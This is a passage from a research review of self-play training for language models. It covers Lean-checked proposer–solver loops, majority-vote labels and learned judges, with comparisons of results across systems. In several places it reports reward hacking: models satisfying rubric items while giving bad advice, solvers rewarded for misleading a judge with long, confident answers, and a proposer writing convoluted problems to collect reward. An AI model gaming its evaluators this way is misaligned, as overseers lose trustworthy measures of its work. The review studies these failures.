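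The idea of narrow scores also supports using rubrics to extend checking to tasks such as medical advice or legal writing. A rubric replaces one vague judgement with a list of specific ones. For a question about a new medicine, it might include whether the answer mentions the patient's other drugs and whether it explains which symptoms need a doctor. A second language model can then grade each point, which should be easier than grading "good advice" as a whole. The rubric and the judge can be imperfect and still be useful, as software tests are.

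But a rubric rewards only what its author thought of. A model could learn to mention every item on the list and still give bad advice, just as a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Schaul warns that feedback from an AI judge is especially easy to exploit once the answers drift from those the judge was built for. Supporters of rubrics can reply that people would notice the bad answers and add new items, as programmers add a test after finding a bug. This keeps the score useful as long as people can recognise a bad answer, but a system that relies on people to add items is no longer closed.

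### Learning from the world's responses

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want AI systems to learn from open-ended problems in the real world. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn from rewards. They accept that game-playing programs never moved beyond simulations with one precise reward to such problems. To address this, they propose "grounded rewards", which measure what happened after the system acted.

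Silver and Sutton mainly criticize human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. A system trained on such ratings can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. Professionals might have given a poor rating to AlphaGo's move 37, which astonished the commentators, but the move could still help to win the game. Silver and Sutton don't object to rewards from people who have experienced the consequences. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report how it tasted, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

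Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding a health assistant based on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor based on exam results. These measures are also substitutes for what people want. A tutor could raise exam results by teaching only what the exam covers. Silver and Sutton anticipate this objection and propose a neural network that combines many such signals into one reward according to the user's goal, and adjusts the combination when the user is dissatisfied. Their system would therefore include a learned judge too, but one that uses measurements.

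Speed is a harder problem. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. If a health assistant had to wait a month to see whether its advice worked, 10,000 users would need about 41 years to produce as many results. A million users would need five months, so this kind of learning may suit products with very many users. It would work much less well for rare diseases, and a health assistant can't try bad advice as freely as AlphaGo Zero tried bad moves.

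The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* accepts the case for learning from real results but objects that people also learn a great deal from one another through language. For example, a warning that a mushroom is poisonous lets the listener learn this without eating it. Silver and Sutton partly allow for this, since they count human interaction as part of a system's experience.

Silver has since founded a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, on this approach. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that it aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Three of its new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar. The company still had no product in June, when it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, according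 to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Some investors take the idea seriously, but there are no results yet by which to judge it.

Sutton founded the company Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital interview about the company, they present the "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Any simulator is therefore an approximation, and a system trained in one will learn some things that are false. They call synthetic data "a big mistake" and want systems to keep learning from the real world for as long as they operate.

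The best reply to Sutton's objection is that a simulator only has to be accurate in the respects that matter for the task. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) describes how the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, collecting years of practice in a few hours. The real robot then walked without any adjustment. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robotics to follow language models, with imitation first and reinforcement learning in simulators afterwards, and wants to build those simulators from real-world data. The objection hardly applies to formal mathematics, because a proof is valid if it follows the rules of logic, and Lean checks those rules directly instead of approximating them.

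Lee points out that simulation works less well for many other tasks, and thinks this is why AI is transforming mathematics and programming faster than law, sales or teaching. On this view, even the Riemann proof is little evidence of how soon AI will change those professions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". That would exclude most of a lawyer's or teacher's work, but Yudkowsky thinks it includes making AI better at building AI.

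## What does self-play achieve in language models when an outside program checks the answers?

Every game of Go starts from an empty board, so AlphaGo Zero could practise without a set of problems. A model that learns to prove theorems or write programs needs problems to work on, and a checker such as Lean can't provide them. In most language-model self-play, the model writes the problems itself.

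### The proposer–solver loop

The model writes a problem as the proposer, then tries to answer it as the solver, usually several times. The checker marks each attempt right or wrong. Training then makes the solver's correct answers more likely and rewards the proposer for problems of suitable difficulty. Some systems use one network for both roles, while others train two copies separately.

Suitable difficulty means that the solver succeeds sometimes but not always. A common training method, GRPO, has the model make a group of attempts at one problem and gives each attempt an advantage,

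A = (r − m) / σ

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r within the group. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If all eight attempts in a group succeed, or all fail, r equals m every time and the model learns nothing. If four succeed, correct answers get +1 and wrong ones −1. If only one succeeds, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. When the solver succeeds on a share s of its attempts, the average size of A is 2√(s(1 − s)), which is largest at s = ½.

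The proposer therefore does the job of a matched opponent in Go, but it's still unclear how hard its problems should be. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate. This favours the hardest problems that the solver can solve, and the easiest 30% in each batch get no reward. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested a reward of 1 − 2|s − ½|, which peaks at a 50% success rate, in the *Absolute Zero* (2025) system. This reward lowered final accuracy by 2%.

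The "zero data" in the full title of *Absolute Zero* means that people added no problems or answers for this stage of training. The system still starts from a pretrained language model, as do nearly all others of this kind. Some start from models already trained extensively on Lean proofs.

### Mathematics from axioms alone

In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) started with a transformer with random weights and gave it only the axioms of one area: propositional logic, the arithmetic of natural numbers, or group theory. This system is the closest match to AlphaZero. The axioms correspond to the rules of the game and a proof checker to the win signal, and the program looks for proofs with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), guided by the network's policy and value.

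A randomly initialized network writes gibberish, so Poesia and colleagues used a program that lists, at each step, the symbols that could continue a well-formed statement. The network chooses only from that list, so its conjectures are always meaningful, although many are false. The proof search proved only 10% to 20% of the first conjectures.

The network also learned from failed proof searches. A search that tries to prove 2 + 1 = 0 may derive 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, and the program stores those steps as a proof of 2 + 1 = 3. A single search could yield hundreds of new true statements. When Poesia and colleagues turned this technique off, the proposer ended up generating only easy problems.

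Training ran for five rounds of 200 conjectures each. Poesia and colleagues tested the program on 35 theorems from a logic textbook and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial. The program had not trained on any of these problems, but its success rate rose steadily from round to round. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all n and m, which requires induction on m.

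So the loop can work without human data, though these theorems are elementary. The experiment was also tiny, with 1,000 conjectures per area compared with AlphaGo Zero's millions of games. More basically, the program couldn't save a theorem and use it in later proofs. Proofs that start from the axioms can be exponentially longer than proofs that build on earlier results, so they soon become too long for the search to find.

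This also affected the conjectures, which got harder mostly by getting longer. In group theory, where multiplying by e changes nothing, the conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). The proof takes nine steps, but the result is of no interest to mathematicians.

### AlphaProof and the Mathematical Olympiad

DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof started with far more human material. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes it as a pretrained language model combined with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

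AlphaProof's training problems came from people. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million of them from ordinary language into Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal problems. It tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, so even a mistranslated problem could be useful for practice, because it was still a precise statement and Lean could check a proof or disproof of it.

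Kripner and Straka, who modelled their prover's tree search on AlphaProof's, describe two ways this kind of search differs from AlphaZero's. The reward is minus the depth of the finished proof, so the value estimates how many steps remain instead of who will win. The program also never has to commit to a move, because it runs one long search for each theorem and can return to any point in the tree to try new tactics.

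For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), DeepMind's AlphaProof also generated variations of each contest problem and trained on them to help it prove the original. It solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. DeepMind's geometry program solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. However, people had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of 4.5 hours.

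A contest score can't show how much search, the million human problems and the self-made variations each contributed to this result. Other provers have since done much better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle, which also uses MCTS, reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO, and that two other systems solved all 12 problems of that year's Putnam competition for undergraduates. Many strong provers write a whole proof as text, without a tree search. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small models with a search could compete with these provers when given the same amount of computation.

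### Provers that write their own theorems

AlphaProof worked mainly through a fixed collection of problems, whereas in *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained a language model to add new ones. Its proposer learned from the earlier conjectures that the solver could only just prove, so its conjectures became harder as the solver improved. The system proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a collection of problems in Lean. The previous best was 13.1%, achieved by repeatedly training a model on its own correct proofs without writing new problems. Other differences between the two systems may explain part of the gain.

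*LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that the conjectures from Dong and Ma's system clustered in a few topics, even when the system started from varied statements, and that training became unstable as the mix of problems changed.

Dong and Ma then worked with Bailey and colleagues on a system designed to keep improving over much longer runs. The team fixed a set of 3,323 Lean problems, ranging from school to undergraduate level, and asked how many the system could eventually solve. The starting model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, has 7 billion parameters and had already had extensive reinforcement learning on Lean. Each round works as follows:

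- The solver tries every target problem eight times.
- For each target that it has never solved, the proposer writes an easier, related problem, which the solver also tries eight times.
- Lean checks all the proofs.
- A third copy of the model, the guide, scores how relevant each new problem is to its target and how cleanly it is stated.
- The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for problems that it solves at most half the time. The proposer's reward is its difficulty reward multiplied by the guide's score.

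This loop still depends partly on human judgment, through the guide. Bailey and colleagues read the problems proposed in a long trial run, then wrote instructions telling the guide to give lower scores to problems with the flaws they had seen. But the guide only influences which problems the proposer writes, and Lean alone decides whether a proof is correct.

To compare methods over the long run, they fitted a curve to the share of targets solved so far,

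R = R₀ + (L − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where C is the number of proof attempts generated, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and M and B set where and how steeply the curve rises. L is the projected ceiling, the share that the method would approach with unlimited computation. Self-play with the guide had a ceiling 7% higher than the best version of plain reinforcement learning on the same targets. It had actually passed the other method's projected ceiling within 80 rounds, so this advantage doesn't depend entirely on extrapolation.

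After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family. The comparison is uneven, because the large model had four attempts at each problem and no training on them, while the small one had about 1,600 attempts at each and learned throughout. Still, it shows that enough practice on a fixed set of problems can make up for a large difference in model size.

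### Why proposers drift towards convoluted problems

Bailey and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full system | Projected ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Projected ceiling of 65.5% |
| Guide, but the proposer doesn't learn | Worse than having no guide, better than plain reinforcement learning |
| No guide, and the proposer doesn't see the unsolved targets | No better than plain reinforcement learning |

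Without the guide, the proposer eventually learned to write long statements that joined many claims with "or". Such statements made up over 80% of its problems, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the statements to prove grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The problems had the right difficulty, so the proposer received its reward, but training on them did little to help the solver with the targets, even though the solver had more solvable problems to train on than in the full system.

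This failure lowered the projected ceiling by only 1.6 percentage points, although it looks dramatic. Bailey and colleagues treat differences of less than about 1.1% with caution, because their estimates vary by that much when they drop half the data. The full system was ahead throughout training, so the guide probably helps, but showing the proposer the unsolved targets seems to matter more.

When the proposer didn't learn, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems the proposer wrote, and then had little left to practise on. AlphaProof also used a fixed model to generate its variations at the IMO, so it might have had the same trouble in a longer run.

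The solver can also stop the proposer from learning. With one common training method, the solver's answers lost their variety, so it solved a given problem either on every attempt or on none. Neither outcome earned the proposer a reward, and the system did no better than it would have without a proposer.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, analyse when the solver in such a loop can keep proving new theorems. They treat theorems as points in an infinite network and connect two theorems if any prover would have nearly the same chance of proving either. The proposer takes random steps from known theorems to their neighbours. They prove that the number of theorems the solver can prove then grows exponentially with the number of rounds, provided that the network is well connected, meaning that for every finite group of theorems, at least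 a fixed fraction of the group's connections lead out of it.

If every theorem has three neighbours and the network branches like a tree, a connected group of n theorems has n + 2 connections leading out, so there are always plenty of new theorems within reach. If the theorems instead formed a line, a connected group of any size would have only two connections leading out, and the solver could advance only at the two ends.

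The theorem assumes this connectedness, and also assumes that training on a sample of theorems teaches the solver to prove most others of the same kind. It counts theorems whether or not they are interesting, so exponential growth could consist of ever longer sums. Chen and Li therefore propose a second measure, which counts the theorems within a few steps of any that the solver can prove. Six proofs spread over two areas of mathematics score higher than six in one area, because they bring more new theorems within reach. Their improved proposer chooses neighbours that are spread as widely as possible. Unlike the guide, it doesn't have to judge what looks elegant, but a widely spread set of theorems could still be uninteresting.

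### Programs and games

*Absolute Zero* applied the loop to programming. The model writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the output. This gives three kinds of task. If the program squares a number and adds one, for example, the solver might have to:

- predict the output for the input 3,
- find an input that gives 10, or
- write the program after seeing that 1 gives 2, 2 gives 5 and 3 gives 10.

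The computer rejects programs that fail to run, are unsafe or give different results each time. Chae and colleagues report that the trained model improved significantly on mathematics problems, although it had practised only on code. They also found that its proposer wrote harder problems as training went on.

The same loop suits software repair, because a proposer can plant a bug in a working program and the program's tests can check the repair. Bailey and colleagues list *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, by Choi and colleagues, among the methods that base their generated problems on real data.

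In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes whole interactive games in Python. In one example, a word-guessing game, the program hides a word, marks the letters of each guess and gives a reward of 1 for finding the word within six tries. The proposer also writes a hint for the solver. In another game, the solver's average score was 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, which gave the game a hint score of 0.35. A hint makes no difference in a game that the solver has mastered or has no hope of winning. The hint score makes up 40% of the proposer's full reward, and the rest depends on whether the solver wins about half of its games.

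In this system, the model writes both the problem and its checker. Running the code gives a definite score, but a mistake in it could reward the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues test that each game runs before using it, and measure success on eight separate benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles. The table shows average scores for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 30 billion |
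|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 38.9 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Fixed games written by the starting model | 39.9 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Fixed set of 400 hand-built environments | 42.5 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 44.1 | 55.5 | 58.3 |

The largest model scored 8.1 points above its starting point and 5.3 above the best fixed set. Most of the improvement came from four sets of generated puzzles, which resemble the training games. Scores on these rose by 13 points on average, compared with about 3 on the other four benchmarks.

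SPADE also depends on human writing during training. The proposer reads passages from 15,000 documents, such as web pages and textbooks, and bases its games on them. Without these documents, the average score fell from 58.3 to 53.5, and the games became nearly identical. At one point the proposer wrote the same maze task 41 times in a row. A fixed set of games that the stronger model GPT-5.5 wrote using the documents reached only 53.0. Good results therefore required both the documents and a proposer that adapted to the solver. Each version's score comes from the checkpoint that did best on these same benchmarks, which probably inflates all the scores a little.

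*SPIRAL* (2025) is closer to self-play in Go. A language model plays text-based zero-sum games against itself, so the system needs no proposer. *SPIRAL* argues that practice at these games also improves other reasoning, including in mathematics. SPADE's results suggest that such transfer can be small, though its games are mostly puzzles rather than contests. Its largest model improved by only 1.3 and 0.9 points on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

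### New abilities or better use of old ones

A higher score after training can mean two things. The model may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may now give reliably an answer that it used to give occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

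1 − (1 − p)^k

In this example, training makes a model better at one problem and worse at another:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does much better than the base model with one attempt and much worse with a hundred. Yue and colleagues ran pass@k experiments of this kind in 2025 and, according to Chae and colleagues, argued that reinforcement learning with a checker mainly sharpens what a model can already do. SPADE's scores can't show whether this is true of SPADE, because its mathematics and programming benchmarks measure the success of single attempts.

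Chae and colleagues repeated the test on two models trained with *Absolute Zero*, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The trained models did better than the starting models when k was small and worse when it was large. The drop at large k wasn't statistically significant, so self-play may not have removed any abilities, but there was no sign that it had added any.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Training can't reinforce an answer that has zero probability, but language models normally give every possible text at least a tiny probability. The limit therefore applies in practice to answers too rare to turn up during training, and training on easier problems can make those answers more likely. If a proof has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in each attempt, 1,600 attempts will find it only 1.6% of the time. If training on related problems raises that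 chance to 1 in 1,000, the same number of attempts will find it 80% of the time.

Bailey and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen. Self-play solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that plain reinforcement learning never solved. This somewhat overstates the difference, because they chose problems that plain reinforcement learning had failed to solve and the self-play run made twice as many attempts. However, self-play also solved more targets overall than repeated sampling from the starting model, which is in effect a pass@k test with a very large k. The model had no proofs of the targets to copy, so it had to find each one itself.

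The two studies may not conflict. The proposer in *Absolute Zero* builds on its own earlier tasks and doesn't aim at any particular unsolved problem. When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide and took the targets out of their proposer's instructions, self-play lost its whole advantage over plain reinforcement learning. Poesia and colleagues' program is a clearer case of new ability, since it started with random weights and had no mathematical knowledge to sharpen. For models that start from human text, the best evidence of new abilities comes from Lean proofs of problems that the model practised towards for hundreds of rounds.

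## What happens when the language model judges its own answers?

Most questions people ask a language model have no checker like Lean, so self-play needs a substitute for the win signal. Researchers have tried three: the model's most common answer, a grade from a language model acting as judge, and the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own text.

SPIN, an early method from 2024, needed no substitute because it kept human answers as its target. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes SPIN as comparing the model's own responses with reference responses from an existing training set. Training makes the reference response more likely and the model's own less likely.

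Suppose people answer a question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, while the model gives each answer half the time. If we pair human and model answers at random, the human answer is A and the model's is B in 35% of pairs, and the reverse holds in 15%. Training therefore moves the model towards A, even if B is the right answer. Once the model also gives A 70% of the time, each kind of pair makes up 21% of the total and their effects cancel. SPIN can bring a model up to the level of its human data, but its reward doesn't favour answers better than the human ones.

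### How a vote can reward a mistake

A majority vote does without human answers. The solver answers a question several times, and training treats the most common answer as correct.

Suppose 60% of the solver's answers to a question are the same wrong answer, 30% are right, and 10% are other mistakes. Under GRPO, the popular wrong answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.6)/0.49, or +0.82. Every other answer gets −1.22, including the right one. Training makes the popular mistake more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. Measuring confidence instead of counting votes wouldn't help, because the model also becomes more confident in the mistake.

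Votes are still useful when the solver's mistakes differ. Suppose that on 70 out of 100 questions, the right answer is the most common one and appears 60% of the time. On the other 30, it appears only 20% of the time and a wrong answer is more common. The solver starts with an average score of 48%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, the score rises to 70%. Learning then stops, because all the answers to each question agree and every advantage is zero. The chess models that outplayed the weak players they had learned from improved in much the same way, by favouring common moves. The 70% isn't a strict limit, because practice on one question can improve the answers to another. But voting can't reveal a mistake that most of the answers share.

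### R-Zero's early gains and later decline

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of the same pretrained model, one to propose mathematics problems and one to solve them, and relies on votes among the solver's answers. The solver answers each problem ten times. The proposer's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, the same form that Chae and colleagues tested, but p is the share of answers that match the most common one, not the share that are correct. The proposer loses some of this reward if it writes similar problems in the same batch. It then writes 8,000 problems, and the solver trains only on those where three to seven of its ten answers matched the most common one.

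The reward steers the proposer towards problems on which the vote is unreliable. The proposer can earn the same reward for a problem the solver gets right half the time as for one on which it makes the same mistake half the time. Huang and colleagues filter out problems with very little agreement, partly because such problems are often ambiguous or have an unreliable majority answer. Without this filter, the 4-billion-parameter model's average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7.

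Three rounds of training raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1 for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and from 49.2 to 54.7 for the one with 8 billion. The paper's main results table gives slightly different averages. Training the proposer helped from the first round, after which the smaller model scored 3.7 points higher than a version that had practised on problems from an untrained proposer, and the larger model scored 1.5 points higher.

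Performance eventually fell with more rounds at every model size Huang and colleagues tested. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds before declining. One likely reason is that the most common answer is right less often as the problems get harder, so the solver trains on more false labels.

Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, found a similar pattern with a different method in which models also label their own training data. By the third round, the average mathematics score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 45.3 to 50.6 for one with 7 billion. Further rounds brought little improvement or made the models worse. The researchers attribute this to errors building up in the labels.

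### The same problem in different words

Repetitive problems are another possible cause of R-Zero's decline, besides false labels. R-Zero penalizes the proposer for writing similar problems, but it compares only their wording, and only within a batch. Suppose the proposer writes that a farm has chickens and rabbits with 10 heads and 28 legs, and later that a car park has 10 motorcycles and cars with 28 wheels. The two problems share few words, but both require solving x + y = 10 and 2x + 4y = 28, so a solver that can do one learns little from the other.

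Li, He and colleagues (*R-Diverse*, 2026) found that R-Zero's penalty fell during training, as if the problems were becoming more varied, even though the underlying repetition rose both within and between rounds. They used a separate coding model to turn each problem into a short program that solves it, and compared the programs instead of the wording. Their proposer also loses reward for repeating problems from earlier rounds, and the solver keeps practising on some of those old problems.

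With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 52.6 on the mathematics benchmarks after five rounds, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 56.5. After three rounds, the same number as R-Zero, they scored 50.7 and 55.4, which is 1.6 and 0.7 points higher than R-Zero. R-Diverse improved while still labeling its problems by vote, so repetition probably caused part of R-Zero's decline. The comparison is not entirely even, though, because the coding model brings in knowledge from its own training.

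### More data without more to learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They argue that a loop stalls when it keeps making data without giving the next round more learnable information. They measure this information by epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from data.

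To test the idea, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for nine rounds on the three kinds of programming task from *Absolute Zero* and estimated the epiplexity of each round's problems.

| Task | Solver's reward, first and last round | Epiplexity in rounds 1 to 9, in thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program from examples | −0.30, −0.15 | 76, 77, 459, 460, 77, 77, 462, 77, 474 |
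| Find an input that gives the output | 0.15, 0.94 | 49, 49, 49, 163, 50, 178, 181, 183, 49 |
| Predict the output | −0.04, 0.32 | 146, 156, 149, 157, 45, 45, 152, 152, 160 |

The solver's reward rose on all three tasks, but epiplexity jumped up and down. Liu and colleagues conclude that a rising reward doesn't show that a loop is still producing useful data. A computer checked the answers in this experiment, so false labels can't explain the jumps.

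The size of the jumps is harder to interpret. On each task, the estimates mostly switch between a low level and a high one. This may be partly due to the estimation method, which trains a model on the data for several passes and takes the estimate from the pass with the best overall score. A small change in the data could change which pass is chosen. Liu and colleagues also caution that epiplexity is a new measure and that not all learnable structure is useful for a task.

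They propose three remedies:

- Update the proposer and the judge whenever the solver improves, so that all three roles keep pace.
- Give the model more parameters or more computation per answer as the data become richer.
- Have the proposer look for outside information that suits the solver's current weaknesses.

They didn't run any of these remedies in a training loop, but another of their experiments is relevant to the second remedy. It measured how much models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters could learn from the same generated problems. The amount rose with model size and then fell, which they attribute to large models memorising the data. Adding parameters may therefore not be enough to keep a loop going.

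### Is judging easier than answering?

Supporters of self-judged training can reply that a model may recognise a good answer even if it rarely produces one. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, is much easier than solving one. If judging is easier, the model can improve by training on the answers it judges to be good.

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and as a judge it accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are right. Training on these could raise the model's score towards 64%. But the remaining wrong answers are ones the judge mistakenly accepted. If the model learns to give only answers like those, right or wrong, that the judge accepted, the judge will accept nearly everything and can't improve the model any further, even though many answers are still wrong.

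Some tasks have no gap between a model's ability to judge answers and its ability to produce them. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that answer and also accept it, because judging the answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. Liu and colleagues didn't measure the gap, but they expect it to be large in mathematics, very small in grammar correction, and possibly reversed in healthcare, where judging an answer could be harder than giving one.

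Yu and colleagues tested how easily language models are misled as judges, using 150 examples in which an answer's length, formatting or tone could distract from its quality. Without further guidance, nine models preferred the right answer between 36% and 54% of the time, about as often as guessing or worse. With a rubric, they preferred it 64% to 84% of the time. The examples were meant to be misleading, so the models probably do better on ordinary answers. But a solver trained against a judge is rewarded for misleading it, for example with answers that are long and confident but no better.

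*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and concludes that self-improvement is strongest where feedback is most reliable. It ranks formal verifiers highest and a model's assessment of itself lowest. It also cites experiments in which models without outside feedback largely failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Most of the surveyed papers were only months old, so the ranking may change.

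### Training without a judge, or with one that learns

Open-ended writing has no single right answer that a vote could identify. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to avoid both votes and judges in *G-Zero*. Their proposer writes a request and a hint. The solver answers once without the hint and once with it, and training makes the answer written with the hint more likely.

The proposer's reward depends on how much the hint changes the solver's view of its first answer:

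δ = the average over the answer's tokens of [log P(token without the hint) − log P(token with the hint)]

In the first round's training data for Qwen3 8B, the average δ for each type of request was between 0.04 and 0.06, so the hint made each token of the first answer about 5% less likely. The reward is high when a hint makes the solver much less likely to give its first answer, which a misleading hint can also do. The proof that the method works assumes that answers written with hints are nearly always better, apart from a limited amount of error.

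The gains were small. After two rounds, the average over seven measures of conversation, instruction following and mathematics rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3 8B, and from 42.8 to 43.9 for a Llama model of the same size. R-Zero lowered both averages, to 32.6 and 40.9, although it improved Qwen's performance in mathematics.

Chu and colleagues took the opposite approach in J-Zero and trained a judge along with the proposer and solver. Letting the judge learn from its own grades could reinforce its errors, so they built pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it:

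- The solver's answer should beat the proposer's, because only the solver trains to answer well.
- An answer that combines solutions to several smaller parts of the task should beat one that the solver writes in a single attempt.

They tested these assumptions by using another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to compare the answers. It rated the solver's answer better than the proposer's 88% of the time in the first round and about 66% later. The combined answer won only 21% of the time in the first round, so most of those labels were probably wrong. From the fourth round on, it won more than half the time. The two kinds of pair are therefore useful at different stages.

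The table shows the average scores Chu and colleagues measured for each method at its best round. "Checkable" covers mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following.

| Training | Checkable, 4B model | Checkable, 8B model | Open-ended, 4B model | Open-ended, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 44.9 | 50.7 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 53.1 | 10.9 | 15.3 |
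| R-Zero | 49.6 | 55.0 | 12.7 | 15.5 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | not tested | 16.4 | not tested |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 58.6 | 20.8 | 23.4 |

J-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model improved in all ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two. The version of J-Zero with a fixed judge kept up for three rounds and then levelled off, which would be consistent with the solver having learned all it could from that judge.

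The phrase "zero data" in J-Zero's full title is misleading, because the judge began as a ready-made reward model, a network already trained to predict which of two answers is better. Even without further training, this judge accounts for 7.8 of the 9.5 points that the smaller model gained on checkable tasks, and 6.8 of the 11.2 on open-ended ones. About two thirds of the open-ended gain comes from a single benchmark, AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares the answers, so some of that gain may reflect a style that automatic judges rate highly.

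### Documents and a few human examples

A loop can also take its answers from outside the model. In SPICE, the proposer reads a document and writes a question whose answer is in the text. The solver answers without seeing the document and is rewarded for matching the text. This gives the solver access to facts that neither copy of the model had learned, which a vote can't do.

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to models that use a search engine. The proposer starts with an answer, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it and writes a question that leads to it. The proposer could win by asking something unanswerable, so the solver must first answer the question using the documents the proposer found, mixed with some irrelevant ones. If it succeeds, the question counts as valid, and the solver then tries to answer it by searching on its own.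 Lu and colleagues report improvements on a range of search benchmarks. The validity check shows that the documents support the intended answer, but the documents could be wrong, or the question could have a second answer.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes R-Few, which keeps R-Zero's votes but adds human examples. These are 1% or 5% of a set of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The proposer is given up to five of these examples before it writes a problem, and the solver also trains on them. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning, with training starting from the same two Qwen3 models.

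| Training | Source of the answers | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | A computer running code | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | Votes | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | Votes and about 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | Votes and about 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | All 232,000 human examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

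Both ways of bringing in outside material did better than R-Zero. For the larger model, R-Few with 5% of the human examples scored slightly higher than General-Reasoner, which trained on all of them, but for the smaller model it scored 3.6 points lower. Yu and colleagues copied the Absolute Zero and SPICE scores from the SPICE paper and ran R-Zero themselves, so small differences may not mean much. Absolute Zero came last among the trained models despite having an exact checker, probably because it practised only on code and most of these benchmarks test other subjects.

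The human examples also kept the problems varied. In R-Zero, a measure of variety based on pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later recovered, but mainly because the problems had become much longer. R-Few's problems stayed steady in length and variety.

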